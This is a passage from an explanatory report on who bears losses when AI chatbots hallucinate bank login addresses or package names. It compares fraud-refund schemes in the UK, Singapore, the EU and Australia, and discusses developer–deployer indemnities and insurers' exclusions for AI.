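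The difficulty is clearest with free registries. A commercial developer that pays for losses can spread them over its customers by adding a fraction of a cent to the price of each answer. PyPI is free, so it has no price to raise, and making it pay wouldn't stop the AI companies' models from inventing package names. The registry may still be the cheapest avoider for a name that every model invents. AI companies could pay for its staff to review such names, which would use the registry's control over names without making it the companies' insurer.

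A company that publishes an open model for download doesn't know who runs the copies and often earns nothing from them. If it had to pay for every loss they caused, it might stop publishing, and researchers and small firms would lose the models they rely on. Holding the deployer responsible would make more sense, because the deployer has paying customers and can add checks. A programmer who runs a free model at home has no deployer to sue, but does control how the model generates text, which the best-tested check on package names requires. A company releasing a model could include such a check at little cost, and a court might reasonably ask why it hadn't.

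All of these approaches depend on victims suing. A consumer who has lost $8,000 will rarely pay a lawyer to find out whether a state assigns part of the fault to a thief who isn't in court, so the developer may never bear the loss, even under a well-designed rule. Some countries have dealt with this by requiring banks to reimburse victims first.

### Refunds from the bank

In most rich countries, the consumer in the login case should ask the bank for a refund before considering a claim against the developer. The attacker made the transfer with stolen details, so the payment was unauthorised. Under US federal rules, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of learning of it can lose at most $50. Reporting later raises the limit to $500, and a long delay can increase the loss further.

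The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on nearly the same facts on 15 October 2026. Its press release, *Payment services* (2026), describes a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the thief transferred the equivalent of about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day. A bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of committing the fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. It can claim the money back later if it proves that the customer's gross negligence caused the loss.

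This helps a deceived European consumer far more than a product liability claim that excludes stolen money. It also helps the firm in the package case somewhat, because the directive's refund rule covers companies. However, a bank can agree terms with a business customer that leave the customer with more of the final loss. In the United States, a business usually bears such a loss if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure and acted in good faith.

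Banks traditionally owed nothing, however, when the victim made the payment, because the customer had authorised it. A fake login page could lead to such a payment by persuading the customer to move money to a "safe" account. The newer schemes mostly address this gap, and they differ on who else should pay.

### Four schemes for sharing fraud losses

#### United Kingdom

Britain has the most experience with compulsory refunds for authorised payments. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people whom fraudsters tricked into sending money. This requirement replaced a voluntary code (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The victim's bank refunds the customer, and the firm that received the money repays the bank half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review for the regulator (APP stands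 for authorised push payment). The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly careless.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that by 31 March 2026, victims had received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the scheme covered. Firms had rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. Frontier estimated that the policy had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000.

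One worry is that people who expect a refund will stop taking care, a problem known as moral hazard. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard or of firms leaving the market. The British evidence weakens the argument that compensating chatbot users would make them careless. But chatbot users may behave differently from bank customers, because few people expect a chatbot's developer to refund them.

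The even split is simple, but Grant Thornton points out that the two firms have no formal way to settle a disagreement about whether the victim deserved a refund. Some British banks also object to paying for frauds that begin on other companies' services. The Paypers reports that they want technology, telecommunications and social media companies to contribute.

#### Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and covers unauthorised transactions after phishing. It assigns the loss in a set order, which Fintech News Singapore calls a "waterfall" approach. The bank or payment firm is expected to bear the full loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending transaction alerts. Otherwise, the mobile operator is expected to bear the full loss if it failed in one of its own, such as filtering text messages with malicious links. If both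 met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

When the authorities proposed the framework, they said they knew of no other jurisdiction that included telecommunications operators in such a scheme (Malay Mail, 2023). The design is closer to Calabresi's idea than the British scheme is, because each company pays for neglecting precautions within its control. But the customer in the login case could easily recover nothing. If the bank had sent its alerts, the claim would pass to the mobile operator, which carried no scam message because the false address came from a chatbot.

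#### European Union

The EU is replacing the directive that the court applied in the Polish case with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so victims can't use them before autumn 2028.

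Under Article 59, a bank must refund a consumer who was manipulated by a fraudster posing as the bank through "communication channels attributed to" it. The consumer has to report the fraud to the police and the bank, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence. The Portugal Brief mentions no upper limit on the refund.

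The drafters were evidently thinking of faked caller names and email addresses. A chatbot that tells a customer "this is your bank's login page" also attributes a channel to the bank, but a bank could reply that the words cover only channels that appear to come from it. This matters only if the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment, because the ordinary refund rule covers theft using stolen login details.

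Following a chatbot's answer would probably not count as gross negligence. The preamble to the Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text describes gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a password beside the card in an easily readable form. Under the preamble, courts should consider how new and complex the fraud was and whether the bank gave a specific warning. It also notes that member states interpret the term very differently.

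According to Linklaters, the regulation also introduces a duty for online platforms to compensate payment firms that refunded victims, if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it. René Repasi, one of Parliament's negotiators, called this a "win for the Parliament" in Agence Europe's *Payment services*.

#### Australia

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecommunications companies and large digital platforms. From 31 March 2027, they will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and a company that doesn't may face penalties of up to A$50 million and claims for damages. According to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), the draft codes would require all three sectors to work against brand impersonation, including by monitoring the internet and asking for the removal of fake material. A bank like the one in the login case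 would therefore have to look for copies of its own page.

According to HSF Kramer (2026), the Australian government proposed in May 2026 that companies in breach should normally divide the loss equally. The government also proposed automatic refunds of verified losses below A$3,000, whether or not a company was at fault. The typical Australian victim lost A$400 in 2025, so automatic refunds would settle most claims. Gilbert + Tobin warns that these refunds could become a "honeypot" for criminals running many small scams, because the proposal lacks Britain's exception for gross negligence. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), made on 31 August, set thresholds and exceptions but include neither proposal.

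### Whether the schemes reach AI services

None of the four schemes lists AI developers among those who must pay. *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* (O'Shea, 2025) illustrates the gap with a case from New Zealand, which has no such scheme. O'Shea used Google to check the sender of a suspicious security alert, and the AI summary wrongly confirmed that the address was Google's. O'Shea didn't fall for the scam, but argues that if somebody had, the loss would have stayed with the victim or the victim's bank.

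AI services could still enter the Australian and European schemes as search engines. Australian Treasury intended the draft Australian designation to cover search engines that use generative AI but not dedicated chatbots, even those that can search the web (*Explanatory Statement*, 2025). If that distinction survives, a search engine's owner could have to share a loss caused by a false address in its AI summary, but a chatbot's owner could not. The guidelines for sharing losses would also ignore the part unregulated companies played, according to HSF Kramer, so the bank might pay everything. However, the final designation (Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026)) calls the category "internet search service" and drops the word "engine", which leaves more room to include chatbots.

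ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the rules for that category, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports. According to Burges Salmon, the European Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it can search the web when a user asks something. In Britain, AI tools that provide live internet results count as search services under the Online Safety Act, Mondaq reports.

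The designation doesn't make OpenAI liable to banks. Linklaters describes the new payment duty as one for online platforms, and the Digital Services Act treats platforms and search engines as separate categories. A duty to remove content after a report is also poorly suited to hallucinated addresses, because OpenAI could stop its model from repeating a false address, but the fake page is on somebody else's server. In the login case, the chatbot answered without searching, and searching was the Commission's reason for the designation.

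| Scheme | Who bears the loss in the login case | Would the developer contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The bank, under the older rules on unauthorised payments | No |
| Singapore | The bank if it breached a duty, otherwise probably the consumer | No |
| European Union | The bank, unless it proves gross negligence | No, and the new regulation probably wouldn't change this without a prior report |
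| Australia | After March 2027, regulated companies in breach, equally if the proposal becomes law | Only if its chatbot counts as a search service |

A workable adaptation would keep the bank's duty to refund the customer and give the bank a claim against the developer. Banks see many victims, so they could notice that several had followed the same false address, and they can afford to pursue a claim that no single consumer would. The bank's recovery would depend on what triggers the claim. If the developer were liable only if it had ignored a report, as in the EU's rule for platforms, the bank in the login case would recover nothing, because nobody had reported the address. A list of duties like Singapore's could include checking login addresses against an official directory. The developer in the login case would have breached that duty and, under an even split, would owe the bank $4,000.

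Such a rule would need a minimum size threshold. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) proposes covering only platforms with at least 200,000 monthly Australian users whose corporate group earns more than A$1 billion worldwide. A similar threshold would spare volunteers and most publishers of open models. The bank would also have to prove that the address came from the chatbot, which means asking customers for private conversations. Many customers will have deleted them, and some won't want to reveal what else they asked.

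These schemes would help the firm much less in the package and agent cases. Australia protects small businesses as well as individuals, and Britain's scheme covers very small firms, but hostile code that copies passwords looks more like hacking than the deception those rules describe. Businesses usually divide that kind of risk by contract and insurance.

### Indemnities between developer and deployer

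When a deployer builds an application on a developer's model, their contract often decides who finally pays, whatever a court says about fault. It can do this through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's legal costs and damages. The contract doesn't bind the victim, who can sue either company. The EU's new product liability directive lets a victim claim the full amount from any of several liable businesses, which then divide the loss among themselves.

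The indemnities that AI developers advertise mostly concern copyright. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for instance, protected customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from applications they built. OpenAI's indemnity did not cover wrong addresses or malicious packages, and a deployer whose application gave them out could end up paying for OpenAI's defence.

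Suppose the chatbot in the login case belongs to a budgeting app and runs on another company's model. The consumer sues the model's developer and wins $5,000. Under a term like OpenAI's, the developer can pass the $5,000 on to the app's owner. That makes sense if the app could have looked up the address and didn't, but less sense if the developer knew from its own tests that the model kept producing that address and told nobody. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for an exception for known errors or for access to the developer's list of invented names. The list would also help it prevent the loss. Small deployers usually have to accept the standard terms.

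An indemnity is also worth only what the company that gives it can pay. If the app's owner goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay the award itself.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurance could pay where the companies can't, but insurers have been narrowing their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions would rarely affect claims for stolen money, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damaged property. Policies covering professional mistakes that cost customers money matter more to developers and deployers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for those policies, which removes cover for claims based on any use, development or deployment of AI. A software company with this exclusion in its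 policy would have no cover for losses from a hallucinated name, even if its contract with the developer made it responsible for them.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. That policy might not cover a loss caused by a hallucinated package name. If a model invents 4% of package names in testing and 4% in use, it is performing as expected, even if one of those names leads to a large loss. An insurer that covered such losses would have good reason to ask how often a model invents names and whether the company filters them, and to charge more if it doesn't.

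The firm in the package case may find it easier to recover its loss from its own insurer. Many businesses have crime or cyber policies that cover theft by someone who breaks into their computers. Insurers often pay much less when an employee was tricked into sending the money, so the firm would stress that the thief made the transfer with copied passwords. If the insurer pays the $200,000, it normally takes over the firm's claim against the developer. The insurer can afford the lawsuit, but its claim is subject to the same restrictions as the firm's, including any limit on liability in the developer's terms.
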